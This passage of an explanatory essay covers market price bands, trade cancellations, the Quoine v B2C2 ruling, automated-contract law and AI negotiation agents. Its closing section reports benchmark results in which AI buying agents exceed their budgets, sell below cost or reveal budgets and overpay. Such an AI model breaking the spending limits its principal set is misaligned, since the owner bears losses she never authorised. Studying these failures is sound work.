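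The rule has no effect on a currency that has no reference price or for which Binance hasn't set the multipliers. Traders can look these up, but the people most likely to leave an order open for six years are unlikely to check.

### Pausing one stock or the whole market

In June 2010, the SEC (2010) approved the first American response to that year's crash, a five-minute trading pause after a 10% move, with no price band. The pause gave buyers time to arrive and everyone time to check for news. But somebody had to trade at the bad price before the pause could begin, and one mistaken trade could stop trading for everyone else. Limit up-limit down blocks trades outside the band and pauses trading only if the price stays stuck at the band's edge.

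The main exchange restarts trading with an auction, which also has a price limit. If the $40 stock paused at $38.00, the auction price can't be lower than $36.10, another 5% down. If the stock can't reopen within that limit, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and lowers the limit by another $1.90.

All US stock trading also stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The triggers were looser in 2010, and none of them operated on 6 May, when the Dow Jones index fell as much as 9.16% below its previous close, according to Schapiro's *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (2010). A fall that large would probably set off today's 7% trigger. But because an index is an average, a market-wide halt gives no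 protection when only a few stocks collapse.

On 24 August 2015, US stocks opened sharply lower, and some exchange-traded funds sold for far less than the stocks they held were worth. That day had more than a thousand single-stock pauses, compared with about 43 on an average day in 2025.

Pauses can widen a gap like this. As in 2010, market makers may stay out of a fund if they can't safely trade the stocks it holds. They also have to worry that trading in the fund will pause before they can resell its shares.

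Bands can also hold a price at the wrong level. Suppose a fund's stocks are worth $95 a share, but panicked orders at the opening set its first price at $70. With a 10% band, nobody may pay more than $77. Buyers who recognise a bargain all bid $77, but no one will sell at that price, so trading pauses. Trading may pause several times before the price gets back to $95.

Markets Media reported that exchanges later planned to reduce the number of pauses and standardise reopenings. The auction limits date from 2017. In 2020 the exchanges stopped doubling the band percentages during the first 15 minutes of the day. Narrower bands catch more bad prices but interrupt more trading at good ones. Pauses are still concentrated at the opening, which accounts for under 4% of regular trading time but had about 17% of the pauses in 2025.

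Some critics argue that bands attract prices. A trader who has to sell today and sees a price of $38.30 may hurry in case a pause at $38.00 locks him in, and his selling then helps cause the pause. This is plausible, especially for interruptions that last hours, but a five-minute delay matters much less to most investors. In 2025, about 89% of limit states ended without a pause. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't settle the question, because nobody knows how many of those prices would have stopped short of their limits without a band.

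### The 60% line

An exchange can also cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous". US exchanges agreed on guidelines for this in October 2009. According to the SEC, an exchange could consider cancelling a trade only if its price differed from the last sale by more than 10% for stocks under $25, 5% for stocks between $25 and $50, or 3% for stocks above $50. Reviews generally had to begin within 30 minutes of the trade and end within another 30.

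Under those guidelines, a sale of a $40 stock below $38 could be cancelled. After the market closed on 6 May 2010, officials from all the exchanges chose a much wider threshold. They cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last trade at or before 2:40. Eric Noll, a Nasdaq executive, told a congressional committee that 60% was a compromise, according to Remmers Report's *Investors Riled Over 60% Rule From Stock Markets Bizzare 20-Minute Crash* (2010). Some compromise was unavoidable because cancelling a sale to help the seller takes the shares away from the buyer.

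For a $40 stock, the cutoff for cancelling a trade was $16. Someone who had sold at $15.90 got his shares back, while someone who had sold at $16.10 lost $23.90 a share despite getting a better price.

Financial Advisor describes an investor named Pinder, whose stop order sold his shares in a Vanguard fund at $41.15 before the price rebounded to $57.71. He had set the order "to take the emotion out of selling". Kiplinger's *Will Flash Crash Trades Stand?* lists the same fund among those with cancelled trades, so other people who sold it for far less had their shares returned, and investors couldn't appeal.

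Any cutoff leaves some traders just on the wrong side of it. If the exchanges had published the 60% figure in advance, sellers would have known that a sale above $16 would stand, and buyers would have known that a purchase at $15 would be cancelled. Both could have chosen their orders accordingly. When officials set the cutoff afterwards, they change the outcome of trades that people can no longer adjust. They can also see which of their members it helps, even if they try to ignore this.

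Some buyers fared worse than the sellers. Themis Trading, a brokerage, gives the example of someone who bought a stock at $3 after it had fallen from $20 and then sold it at $14. The exchange cancels his purchase but not his sale, so he has sold shares he doesn't own. If he has to buy them back at $18, where the stock closed, his apparent $11,000 profit on 1,000 shares becomes a $4,000 loss. A trader who fears this has a good reason to stop bidding in a crash, when sellers most need bids.

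In September 2010 the exchanges adopted fixed thresholds for such events. They would cancel trades at least 10% away from the reference price if the event involved five to 20 stocks, and at least 30% away if it involved more. The SEC said that the process in May had been "not transparent to market participants".

### Letting trades inside the band stand

After limit up-limit down began, the two sets of rules overlapped. A trade in a $60 stock could be inside its 5% band and still more than 3% from the last sale, so an exchange might allow it and then cancel it. Since October 2022, trades inside the bands during regular hours have been final, with a few exceptions. One covers certain errors in the reference price, for example after a stock split. The SEC approved Cboe BZX's rule in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022), mainly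 because traders want to know which trades will stand. Other exchanges have matching rules.

This arrangement depends on the bands being right. On 3 June 2024 the Consolidated Tape Association, which distributes US price data, installed new software that may have sent out wrong bands for 40 stocks, according to the Lewiston Tribune (2024). At about 9:50 a.m., Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares fell within seconds from about $622,000 to $185, and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) halted trading in them. The association fixed the fault after roughly 45 minutes by switching to a backup data centre (Bangkok Post, *NYSE fixes issue that showed 99% drops, triggered trading halts*, 2024), but the Berkshire halt lasted nearly two hours.

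Galik (2024), chief executive of the broker Interactive Brokers, describes the more expensive events that followed in a letter to the SEC, *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024*. During the halt, the data feed kept showing $185 as the last price. Many small investors sent market orders to buy, presumably expecting to pay about that much. The stock reopened at $648,000 and climbed in 98 seconds to $741,971, where some customers bought. It then dropped by more than $100,000 in a few seconds and closed at $631,110.

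The band did little to restrain the price. Berkshire's Class A shares are in neither of the two indexes, so their band is 10% rather than 5%. Ten per cent above $648,000 is $712,800, and the shares traded higher than that, so the reference price must have risen too, to at least $674,500. With less than two minutes of trades to average, the reference price followed the buying upwards.

A broker's credit check could have failed for a similar reason. If it valued each order at the last displayed price, it would have treated a share costing over $600,000 as a $185 purchase. Missing data disabled Citigroup's $100 million warning in 2022 in much the same way.

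The exchanges cancelled the cheap trades and let the expensive ones stand. According to Fortune (2024), NYSE cancelled all the Berkshire trades at or below $603,718.30. That is exactly 3% below $622,390, so NYSE presumably applied the old guideline to the last normal price. The purchases near $740,000 were inside the published bands, and the exchanges concluded they had no authority to review them. Under the old guideline, even a purchase at the reopening price could have been cancelled. Interactive Brokers took over a substantial portion of its customers' trades and lost about $48 million. NYSE rejected its claims for compensation.

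Galik wants exchanges to regain the power to cancel trades inside the bands in extraordinary circumstances, perhaps only if most of them agree. His company has an obvious interest in this, but he is right that nobody can foresee every kind of failure. The weakness in his proposal is that the exchanges had more discretion in May 2010 and unanimously chose a 60% threshold for cancelling trades.

His other proposals look better because they would apply before the trade. For stocks above $10,000, he would limit the band to 5% or $25,000, whichever is less. After a halt caused by an exchange's own systems, the last orderly price would count heavily towards the reference price at first, and its weight would fall to zero over five to ten minutes. Under these rules, nobody could have paid more than about $673,000 just after the reopening. The exchanges haven't adopted them. The committee's 2026 report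 still lists a 10% band for stocks in Berkshire's group and concludes that the previous year's data don't suggest a need to recalibrate.

NYSE didn't cancel the $185 trades until nearly four in the afternoon, hours after the stock had reopened. Galik argues that many customers might have withdrawn their orders if NYSE had cancelled those trades and corrected the displayed price before reopening the stock.

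A mistaken halt is even harder to undo than a mistaken trade. James Angel, a finance professor quoted in Markets Media, asked how anyone could cancel a halt afterward. An investor who wanted to sell during those two hours can't get that chance back.

### Whether cancelling rewards carelessness

If people expect an exchange to cancel their worst trades, they have less reason to avoid making them. In 2010 an investor whose market order sold at one cent got his shares back. The market maker that had bid one cent lost only a windfall, so neither had much reason to behave differently next time.

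But a careless seller couldn't count on a rescue, since a sale at $16.10 would not have been cancelled. Letting the one-cent trades stand would have created a worse incentive, because people could make money by leaving penny bids in every order book and waiting for the next crash.

Price bands make this dilemma smaller. If the reference price is sound, a careless seller of a large company's stock can't get less than 95% of the recent average for most of the day, and he can reasonably bear a loss of that size himself. The June 2024 buyers lost more, up to $110,000 a share at the closing price, but many of them didn't have to pay. Interactive Brokers covered much of the cost to its customers of placing market orders for one of the most expensive shares in the world. That was generous, but the customers probably learned less than they would have from a loss.

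### Overnight trading

US exchanges opened for overnight trading on 6 December 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *US stock markets launch overnight trading*, 2026). They now close for an hour each evening, and at weekends and on holidays. Overnight trading through brokerages and banks made up only 0.8% of the total in the second quarter of 2026 (ABC News, *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday*, 2026). Extreme quotes do the most damage when order books are thin, so the night session has price bands too, under rules in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026).

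| New York time | Price band | Automatic single-stock pause | Can the exchange cancel a trade inside the band? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. | Usually 20%, fixed for the night | No | Yes |
| 4:00 to 9:30 a.m. | None | No | No band applies, but it can cancel clear errors |
| 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. | 5% or 10% for most stocks above $3, moving | Yes | Only in a few cases |
| 4:00 to 8:00 p.m. | None | No | No band applies, but it can cancel clear errors |

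The night bands use two reference prices, the official closing price and the price of the last standard-sized lot sold by 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. Suppose a stock closes at $40, the company announces bad results, and the price at 7:45 is $36. The stock can trade between $28.80 and $48.00 all night. A band based only on the close would have a floor of $32, which might be too high after the news.

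Cheap stocks get much less protection, because each band must be at least $3 from its reference price if the stock closed at $1 or more. A $5 stock can fall to $2 overnight, a drop of 60%. A $2 stock has no floor, because $3 below its reference price is less than zero. Nasdaq has a separate check that rejects some limit orders priced too far from a reference price. PolicyRisk gives the threshold as 10% or 50 cents, whichever is greater.

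If the price hits a night band, trading does not pause automatically, but the stock's main exchange can declare a halt. The halt lasts for the rest of the night session, so that trading resumes when more buyers and sellers are likely to be around. The exchanges will collect data and propose permanent rules later.

A trade inside the night band is also less certain to stand than one inside the daytime band. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that Nasdaq's protections against clearly erroneous trades continue to apply, so the exchange may cancel a purchase made at two in the morning at 19% below the stock's close.

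The night bands end at 4 a.m. because companies often publish results before the market opens, and the exchanges wanted prices to react freely. For the next five and a half hours, a seller who accepts a very bad price can undo the trade only if the exchange agrees to cancel it.

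## Whether an extreme automated price is legally binding

American exchanges can cancel an extreme trade because their rules allow it. On 20 April 2017 Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, cancelled 13 trades although no rule clearly allowed it to. The seller, the trading firm B2C2, sued for breach of contract. It won at trial and again in the Singapore Court of Appeal, in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), with one of the five appeal judges dissenting. The case concerned a price that the person who set it never seriously expected anyone to pay.

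### Ten bitcoin for one ether

B2C2 was a market maker on Quoine's platform. Its program read the 20 best orders on each side of the order book, ignored very small ones and worked out its own quotes from the rest. If there were no orders to read, it would stop. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote nearly all of the program, wanted it to run unsupervised, so he made it add a fallback price, or "deep price", to its internal copy of the book. The deep price was a placeholder, but the program could turn it into a real order. For selling ether, it was 10 bitcoin, about 250 times the market rate in April 2017.

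Quoine was the main market maker on its own platform and estimated that it did around 98% of the market making there. Its quoting program copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, so it stopped producing new ether orders. The alert that should have reported the failure was switched off. For six days traders used up the old orders, and few new ones replaced them.

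Two traders, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. To check whether they could repay, the platform constantly simulated what it would cost to buy the ether back from the orders in its book. When the book has few orders, that cost can look far higher than it would at the normal rate. Suppose a trader owes 100 ether and has 6 bitcoin. At the normal rate of 0.04 bitcoin per ether, he needs 4 bitcoin. But if the book offers only 20 ether at 0.04 and the rest at 0.5, he seems to need 40.8 bitcoin, and the platform forcibly closes his position.

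The Singapore International Commercial Court (2019), which tried the case, found that the platform began buying ether for Pulsar with market orders at 11:31 p.m. on 19 April. The platform used up Quoine's last offers, at about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, then bought from other traders at 0.05 to 1 bitcoin. At 11:52 p.m. B2C2's program offered ether at 10 and 9.99999 bitcoin, and the platform bought it because nothing cheaper was left.

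B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, when the normal rate would have brought in about 12. At B2C2's own benchmark prices, the ether was worth about $15,500 and the bitcoin $3.7 million. Pulsar's account held only 13.5 bitcoin, but the platform debited more than 3,000 without checking the balance.

### What Boonen was thinking

Boonen originally set the deep price close to infinity. He cut it to about 50 bitcoin and then, in June 2016, to 10. Quoine's expert suspected that Boonen wanted to make a trade more likely, since the platform might reject a higher price. The judge believed Boonen, who agreed that he didn't want the price rejected but also gave other reasons for lowering it. The old number applied to every pair of currencies his firm traded, and he thought 50 was too high to protect B2C2 against a bug or a violent market move.

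The judge found that Boonen knew deep-price orders could reach the platform, but not that he "ever considered that there was a real possibility" of anyone trading at that price. On that finding, 10 bitcoin was a deterrent threshold. But Boonen also wanted a price that B2C2 "would not regret" if somebody accepted it, which people usually don't consider when they choose such a number. His program also capped the quantity of ether in each order, which limited B2C2's risk but not how much the buyer could be charged. When the trade happened, B2C2 was happy with it. The judge called the programming "opportunistic" but not "sinister".

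The judge awarded B2C2 damages instead of ordering Quoine to return the bitcoin. Bitcoin's price had risen so much by the time of the trial judgment that he thought a transfer would be too harsh on Quoine. A later hearing would assess the damages if the two sides couldn't agree, so the judgments establish that B2C2 was entitled to profit, but not how much it finally made.

Quoine's expert also wanted to argue that the deep prices were stub quotes and a form of market manipulation. The judge excluded that evidence because it went beyond the questions set for the experts and came too late. Neither court decided whether a securities regulator would have tolerated such quotes.

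### Why the cancellation clause failed

Quoine's terms of use described a filled order as "irreversible". But on 22 March 2017, four weeks before the trades, Quoine had posted a risk statement on its website. In a paragraph on system failures, Quoine warned that its system might produce an "aberrant value" for a price and that it might cancel a trade made at that price.

The appeal judges agreed that this warning had never become part of the contract. Quoine had reserved the right to change its terms "with or without providing notice", but the judges held that users at least needed a reasonable way to find out about a change so they could decide whether to stay. Quoine had only uploaded a page that looked like a summary of risks.

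The majority thought the clause wouldn't have helped Quoine anyway. They read it as covering failures in which the system replaced the price a customer intended with a different one. Here B2C2's program had quoted prices as Boonen had programmed it to, and the platform had bought at the best price available, as designed. The majority also refused to read the clause as letting Quoine cancel any bargain between other people that Quoine found unreasonable.

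Quoine then argued that the contract contained an unwritten power to cancel abnormal trades. Courts supply a missing term only where the parties have left a gap, and this contract left none because it called trades "irreversible". Other exchanges had written this power into their terms, and Quoine did the same in September 2017. The trial judge listed seven things that could have saved Quoine, starting with such a clause. The others included a working alert, a price limit on forced purchases and a check that the customer had the money. With that last check, the platform would have spent only Pulsar's 13.5 bitcoin, but still at a terrible price.

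### When a mistake undoes a contract

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, meaning a mistake by only one side. The rule is narrow, because otherwise anyone could escape a bad bargain by saying he had misunderstood it. In Singapore it has two versions:

- At common law, a contract is void, as if it had never existed, when one party is wrong about a fundamental term and the other party actually knows it.
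- In equity, a more flexible body of rules meant to prevent injustice, a court can set a contract aside when the other party ought to have known of the mistake and also acted unconscionably.

In an earlier Singapore case, a web shop called Digilandmall priced some printers far too low by mistake. A buyer who realised this ordered printers and alerted his friends, who ordered them too. Under the common-law version, they had no contract because they knew the price was wrong.

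The law treats a mistake about the circumstances differently from a mistake about a term. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case of 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats, believing they were old. The judges explained that a seller who knows the buyer believes this can still hold him to the deal, unless the seller also knows that the buyer thinks the contract itself promises old oats.

Pulsar had assumed that it would never trade far from the market price. The trial judge treated this as a mistake about a term, but the Singapore Court of Appeal disagreed. The platform's market orders were for the best price available, and they were filled at that price. Pulsar's mistake was to assume that the platform wouldn't fail, or that safeguards would stop the trading if it did.

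The same distinction works against the builder who posts a price of 50,000 to put customers off. He and the customer both mean 50,000, so neither is mistaken about a term. The builder has only misjudged how likely anyone is to accept. The case is harder if a raider books forty slots knowing that the builder can't do the work, because the raider's conduct might be unconscionable. The majority left open whether equity can help someone who is mistaken only about the circumstances.

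### The programmer's knowledge

Even if the mistake was of the right kind, Quoine had to show that B2C2 knew or should have known about it. At 11:52 p.m. nobody at B2C2 knew that a trade was happening. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, two legal scholars quoted in the judgment, pointed out that a firm trading by software might therefore never know of a mistake at the time of the trade, which would make it immune to claims of mistake. They also thought it unrealistic to assume that a programmer knew about a mistake that had not yet happened.

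The court solved this by examining the programmer's state of mind. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same output, so its behaviour could be traced to how Boonen had programmed it. The programmer's state of mind is relevant from the time of programming until the contract forms. If Boonen had noticed on 17 April that the order book was emptying and had left the program running to profit from it, his innocence when he wrote the program in 2016 wouldn't have protected him.

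The test, in paragraph 103 of the judgment, is whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that his offer "would only ever be accepted" by somebody who was making a mistake, and whether he meant to profit from that. Boonen had thought generally about volatile markets and empty order books. He realised that somebody's error might cause a trade at his price, but he did not think an error was the only possible cause. Quoine's defence therefore failed, although the trial judge called this the most troubling part of the case.

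The words "only ever" make the test very hard to meet. Suppose a programmer expects 19 out of 20 buyers at his price to be buying by mistake and hopes to profit from them. Read literally, the test lets him keep the money because he expects one buyer in 20 not to be mistaken. But in the next paragraph, the judges would attribute knowledge to a programmer who contemplated that a mistake "might arise" and designed his program to exploit it. This looser wording would cover the first programmer, and it better fits the judges' concern with exploitation.

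The test also favors programmers who don't spell out why they chose a price. Writing "this can only trade if somebody's system breaks" in his notes creates evidence against a programmer's firm, so he is safer just entering 10. Courts can limit this by treating deliberate blindness as knowledge, and the standard in equity is what a reasonable person would have known. But the trial judge imagined a reasonable person with Boonen's own reasons and motives, which made that standard fairly easy to meet.

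Quoine wanted the court to ask what the two sides would have agreed if they had met on a trading floor that night. The majority refused in paragraph 104, because the traders and B2C2 had chosen to deal through programs without knowing whether a contract would form or on what terms. They could have bargained for a right of review, which would have let them check a deal before it became final, but they hadn't, and the court wouldn't give them "another last look". David Getts, the woodworker, kept the chance to review his deal by leaving the signature page out of his quote, but a firm whose software accepts orders has to put a right of review in the contract.

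### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, agreed with the majority on most points, including that the traders were not mistaken about a term. They therefore had no remedy at common law, but he thought they should have one in equity.

When people deal with each other directly, he argued, a court looks at the circumstances of the deal. If a seller quotes a price per pound that he obviously meant per piece, a buyer who knows the market will notice. Asking what a programmer believed ten months earlier leaves out those circumstances. Under that test, Quoine would have to prove either that Boonen had foreseen the events of 19 April, which is impossible, or that no honest trade could happen at the price he had set.

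Lord Mance would ask instead whether any reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have seen at once that it must have resulted from a fundamental error. He thought B2C2's own reaction showed that such a trader would. At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown", a message that the trial judgment doesn't mention. Boonen testified that he had also wondered whether something incredible had happened in the market. Lord Mance replied that this thought could hardly have lasted more than a second, because B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges and could see that nothing had. The majority thought the email came too late to count and, if anything, helped Boonen, since a man who had planned to exploit a breakdown wouldn't have been so surprised by one.

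Equity also requires unconscionable conduct. B2C2 had done nothing to cause the mistake, but Lord Mance thought that keeping the gain was enough. He cited his own judgment in an English case about a man who bought a car and received a valuable registration number with it by mistake. The buyer had done nothing wrong at first, but once he knew he hadn't paid for the number, he had to give it back or pay for it.

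He also answered two objections. The first was that Quoine had been careless. He replied that a mouse chewing through a cable could have caused the same trades, and the law needs an answer for that case too. The second was that Quoine could have protected itself with a better contract. He replied that the same is true of the victims in most cases of mistake, and courts still help them. He described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", so in his view people who use them don't accept every result unconditionally.

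### Trying both approaches on other facts

The two approaches often lead to the same result. The table shows how they would probably apply to variations on the case.

| Facts | Majority | Lord Mance |
|---|---|---|
| The trades of 2017 | They stand | The court can undo them |
| Boonen chooses the price to profit from other people's software failures | The court can probably undo them | The court can undo them |
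| Boonen sees the book emptying and keeps the program running to profit | The court can probably undo them | The court can undo them |
| Ether becomes genuinely scarce, and other exchanges quote 8 bitcoin | They stand | They stand |
| A thin book produces a price of twice the market rate | They stand | They probably stand |
| B2C2's program has already resold all the bitcoin to innocent buyers | They stand | The court may leave them alone |

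The majority's answers in the second and third rows assume that equity covers mistakes about circumstances, which they didn't decide.

The last row is close to what happened. B2C2's software immediately began selling the bitcoin to reduce its risk, and had sold nearly a third on nine exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. A firm in that position has sold about a thousand bitcoin it no longer has, and it loses money if it must buy them back at a higher price. Lord Mance noted that nobody had cited these sales as a reason to let the trades stand. Where programs resell within seconds, parties will often be able to give that reason, so his approach might help fewer people than it first seems.

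Lord Mance's test is also harder to apply when nothing has broken, because it requires a breakdown or an error "with equivalent effect". In May 2010 investors sold Accenture shares for one cent. Any trader would have known that they didn't mean to sell at that price, but the exchanges were matching orders as designed, and firms had chosen to withdraw their bids. It's unclear whether a rush of market orders would meet the test.

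The majority's approach has a different weakness, because the outcome depends on what the other side's programmer was thinking when he wrote the program. The losing side can't know this before it trades and may struggle to prove it afterwards. It is also a bit of a stretch to say that customers who accepted a website's standard terms "chose" to go without a right of review.

On the facts of 2017, Lord Mance's result seems fairer. B2C2 would mostly have lost a windfall, and it had recognised the breakdown within hours. But his approach gives a trader no way to be sure that a court will uphold an extreme price, even if he set it for a real emergency. An exchange can get most of the fairness without that uncertainty by stating in its contract which trades it will cancel and how quickly. Under the majority's view, which is the law in Singapore, someone who sets an automated price cannot defend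 himself by saying he never thought anyone would accept it.

### When the program isn't deterministic

The Singapore International Commercial Court compared B2C2's program to a kitchen blender. Because the program had no mind of its own, the judge looked for the person responsible for what it did. He left open how the law should treat a computer that "could be said to have a mind of its own", though he expected the law to develop to deal with one.

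An AI agent doesn't fit the blender comparison well. The company that trained the underlying model knows nothing about a particular purchase, and the owner may have typed only one sentence of instructions. The majority's period of inquiry also covers the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm", so it is more natural to examine what the owner knew. If she tells her agent to look for pricing errors and buy before the sellers notice, she is trying to exploit mistakes.

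Suppose instead that she asks for a cheap printer. The agent finds one at a hundredth of the usual price, writes in its log that this is probably an error, and orders it. If she had noticed the error herself, she would have had no contract, just like Digilandmall's buyers. If only the agent noticed, it is unclear from the majority's reasoning whether she has one. A court would have good reason to read the log, because treating it as irrelevant would let people use an agent to keep bargains they couldn't keep if they ordered in person.

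Lord Mance's approach would need less adapting because it depends on what a reasonable trader would have seen, not on finding a mind behind the program. But an agent may sometimes accept a strange price for a sensible reason that an outsider doesn't know.

The majority also said the parties were content with whatever their algorithms did, at least within the "programmed parameters". An AI agent may misread its instructions and act outside those parameters, but the Singapore Court of Appeal did not need to decide who would then bear the loss.

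### The UN model law and unexpected actions

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has addressed that question in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems, but it has no legal force until a country enacts it.

Under Article 5, nobody can escape a contract solely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 attributes a system's actions to a person, never to the system. The parties can agree on how to attribute them. If they haven't, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system to perform it, even if the result was unexpected. The drafters considered adding a rule on how to establish a user's knowledge or intention but left that to judges.

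Article 8 is about unexpected actions. It is optional, because some of the drafters thought that existing law was good enough and that a special rule might interfere with it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, one party can't rely on an action by the other party's system if both of these conditions are met:

- The party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party didn't expect it.

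The restaurant owner normally pays 18 a kilo for fish and has set her buying agent a ceiling of 90. If the agent pays 89, Article 8 won't help her, because she authorised prices up to 90 and could reasonably have expected such a price. If the agent exceeds the ceiling and pays 120, she may meet the first condition. Her case is weaker if the agent's provider had warned her that it sometimes exceeds budgets, because the guide lists information about how a system works among the relevant factors. She would also have to show that the supplier should have realised that she didn't expect the price. He can't see her ceiling, but he knows what fish usually costs, so her chances improve as the price rises further above that.

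Article 8 is of little help to the builder, because a booking site that accepts a booking at the posted price is doing what he set it up to do. He didn't expect anyone to book, but it was predictable that the site would accept a booking if someone did.

Article 8 would probably revive the judges' disagreement in Quoine's case. Pulsar could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market rate, but it isn't clear whether B2C2 "could reasonably be expected to have known" that at midnight, with everyone asleep. A court could ask what a trader watching the screen would have known, as Lord Mance did, or what B2C2 could have known when its program made the offer, which is closer to the majority's view. B2C2 could also argue that the word "irreversible" in Quoine's terms was an agreement to the contrary, so Article 8 wouldn't apply.

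### Typing errors, chatbots and AI agents

American law also lets two programs form a contract. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, and Ohio's version, reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, allows this "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did.

Under the uniform act's separate rule on errors, someone who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's program can cancel if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the mistake promptly, follow any reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and not have benefited from it. A customer who types 40 kitchens instead of 4, on a site with no confirmation page, could use this rule. The builder who owns the site couldn't, because the rule protects only the person dealing with the other party's program.

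If the customer's AI agent orders 40 kitchens, it's doubtful that the customer can rely on this rule, because the act refers to an error made by an individual. The seller could also reply that its confirmation page gave the agent a chance to correct the order. Ordinary contract law governs mistakes outside the rule, which raises the same questions about what each party knew. The UNCITRAL model law also leaves human typing errors to a 2005 UN convention.

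*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) was a small claim in British Columbia over incorrect information from an airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a funeral, and the chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow claims after the trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was, in effect, a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

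The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, meaning careless false information, not on a contract made by the chatbot. Moffatt won partly because it was reasonable for him to believe what he had read. A customer who coaxes a chatbot into offering a transatlantic flight for one dollar would have trouble showing that he reasonably believed the offer. He would resemble the buyers in the Singapore case who knew that the printers were mispriced. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its central point, that a business is responsible for what its system does, matches Article 7 of the model law.

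Businesses can settle many of these questions in their own contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this purpose, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, for the European Law Institute, which hasn't yet approved them. In 2025 the institute adopted separate model rules for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. The business terms could help two companies that trade regularly and can agree in advance on what their programs may do. They are less useful to a builder whose only contact with a buyer's agent is a single click, unless his booking site already includes them in every sale.

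## How AI agents treat limits and trigger those of others

Courts and the UN model law mostly hold people to what their software does, so anyone who gives an AI agent a spending limit depends on how the agent treats that limit. Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which AI models bargain over imaginary goods. Recent models seldom exceed a limit in these tests, but an agent can stay within its limit and still spend far too much.

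### How a budget becomes an acceptance rule

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI models haggle over 50 real products, including electronic devices, vehicles and homes. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. The buyer had instructions to get the lowest price it could, reject anything over budget, and reveal its budget only if necessary. Nine models played both roles against one another and against themselves, for up to 30 rounds per negotiation.

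Each buyer bargained for each product with five different budgets. For a product with a retail price of 1,000 and a wholesale cost of 700, the budgets were 1,200, 1,000, 850, 700 and 560. With 560 to spend, the buyer should walk away, because the seller would lose money at any price the buyer could pay.

Buyers went over budget in 0.36% of cases with GPT-4o-mini, the lowest rate, and 11.76% with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with the highest. OpenAI's o3, the best negotiator of the nine, did so in 2.73%. All the overspending happened at the three lower budgets, so the rates there must be higher than these averages. Sellers also broke their limit, selling below cost in 0.31% to 7.91% of cases. Another AI model judged whether the two sides had agreed, so a few of these deals may be misreadings.

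When the budget was at or above the retail price, no buyer exceeded it. But the buyers also bargained less, tending to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below the budget. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the most generous budget than with the least generous one. Part of that difference may come from the limit itself, since a buyer with 700 to spend can't agree to 900 without breaking the rules.

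An agent that behaves like this accepts any price within its ceiling. Suppose the restaurant owner tells her agent to buy fish as cheaply as possible and never to pay more than 90 a kilo. She expects it to haggle towards the usual 18 and to go much higher only in a shortage. A supplier opens at 40, and the agent buys because 40 is below 90. On 60 kilos of fish, she overpays by 1,320 a week, and nothing in her records looks wrong because the price is well inside the limit. With a ceiling of 20, the agent would have had to refuse the offer and keep bargaining.

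Zhu and colleagues tested only single negotiations, so they don't show how far a supplier could push the price up over several weeks.

Some buyers paid more than the retail price, even though they knew what it was. This happened mostly with the largest budget, which was 20% above retail. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller often asked for the budget early on, the buyer revealed it, and the seller then based its price on that figure. GPT-4o-mini also sometimes overpaid, although it had the best record of staying within budget.

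These models date from 2025 or earlier, and some were weak even then. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer test, TERMS-Bench, in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. They gave 13 models a reservation price and had each negotiate 1,800 times with a simulated opponent that followed fixed rules. In a third of the negotiations, no price could satisfy both sides.

Seven of the 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, never committed a serious violation such as crossing their reservation price. The worst, Qwen3.6-Plus, did so in 2.06% of negotiations. Better models may not be the only reason for this improvement. Zhang and colleagues made the agents state a price in a fixed format each round, which is easier to check against a limit than free conversation. GPT-4o-mini, by then an old model, had no violations either.

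The models differed much more in the deals they made. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $120 and the seller would accept as little as $100. Based on their average results, Claude Opus 4.6 would pay about $106 as the buyer and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro about $109.50. Both reached a deal more than 99% of the time when one was possible, while GPT-4o-mini failed to in almost half of those cases. A simple program that moved 30% of the way towards its limit with each offer did better overall.

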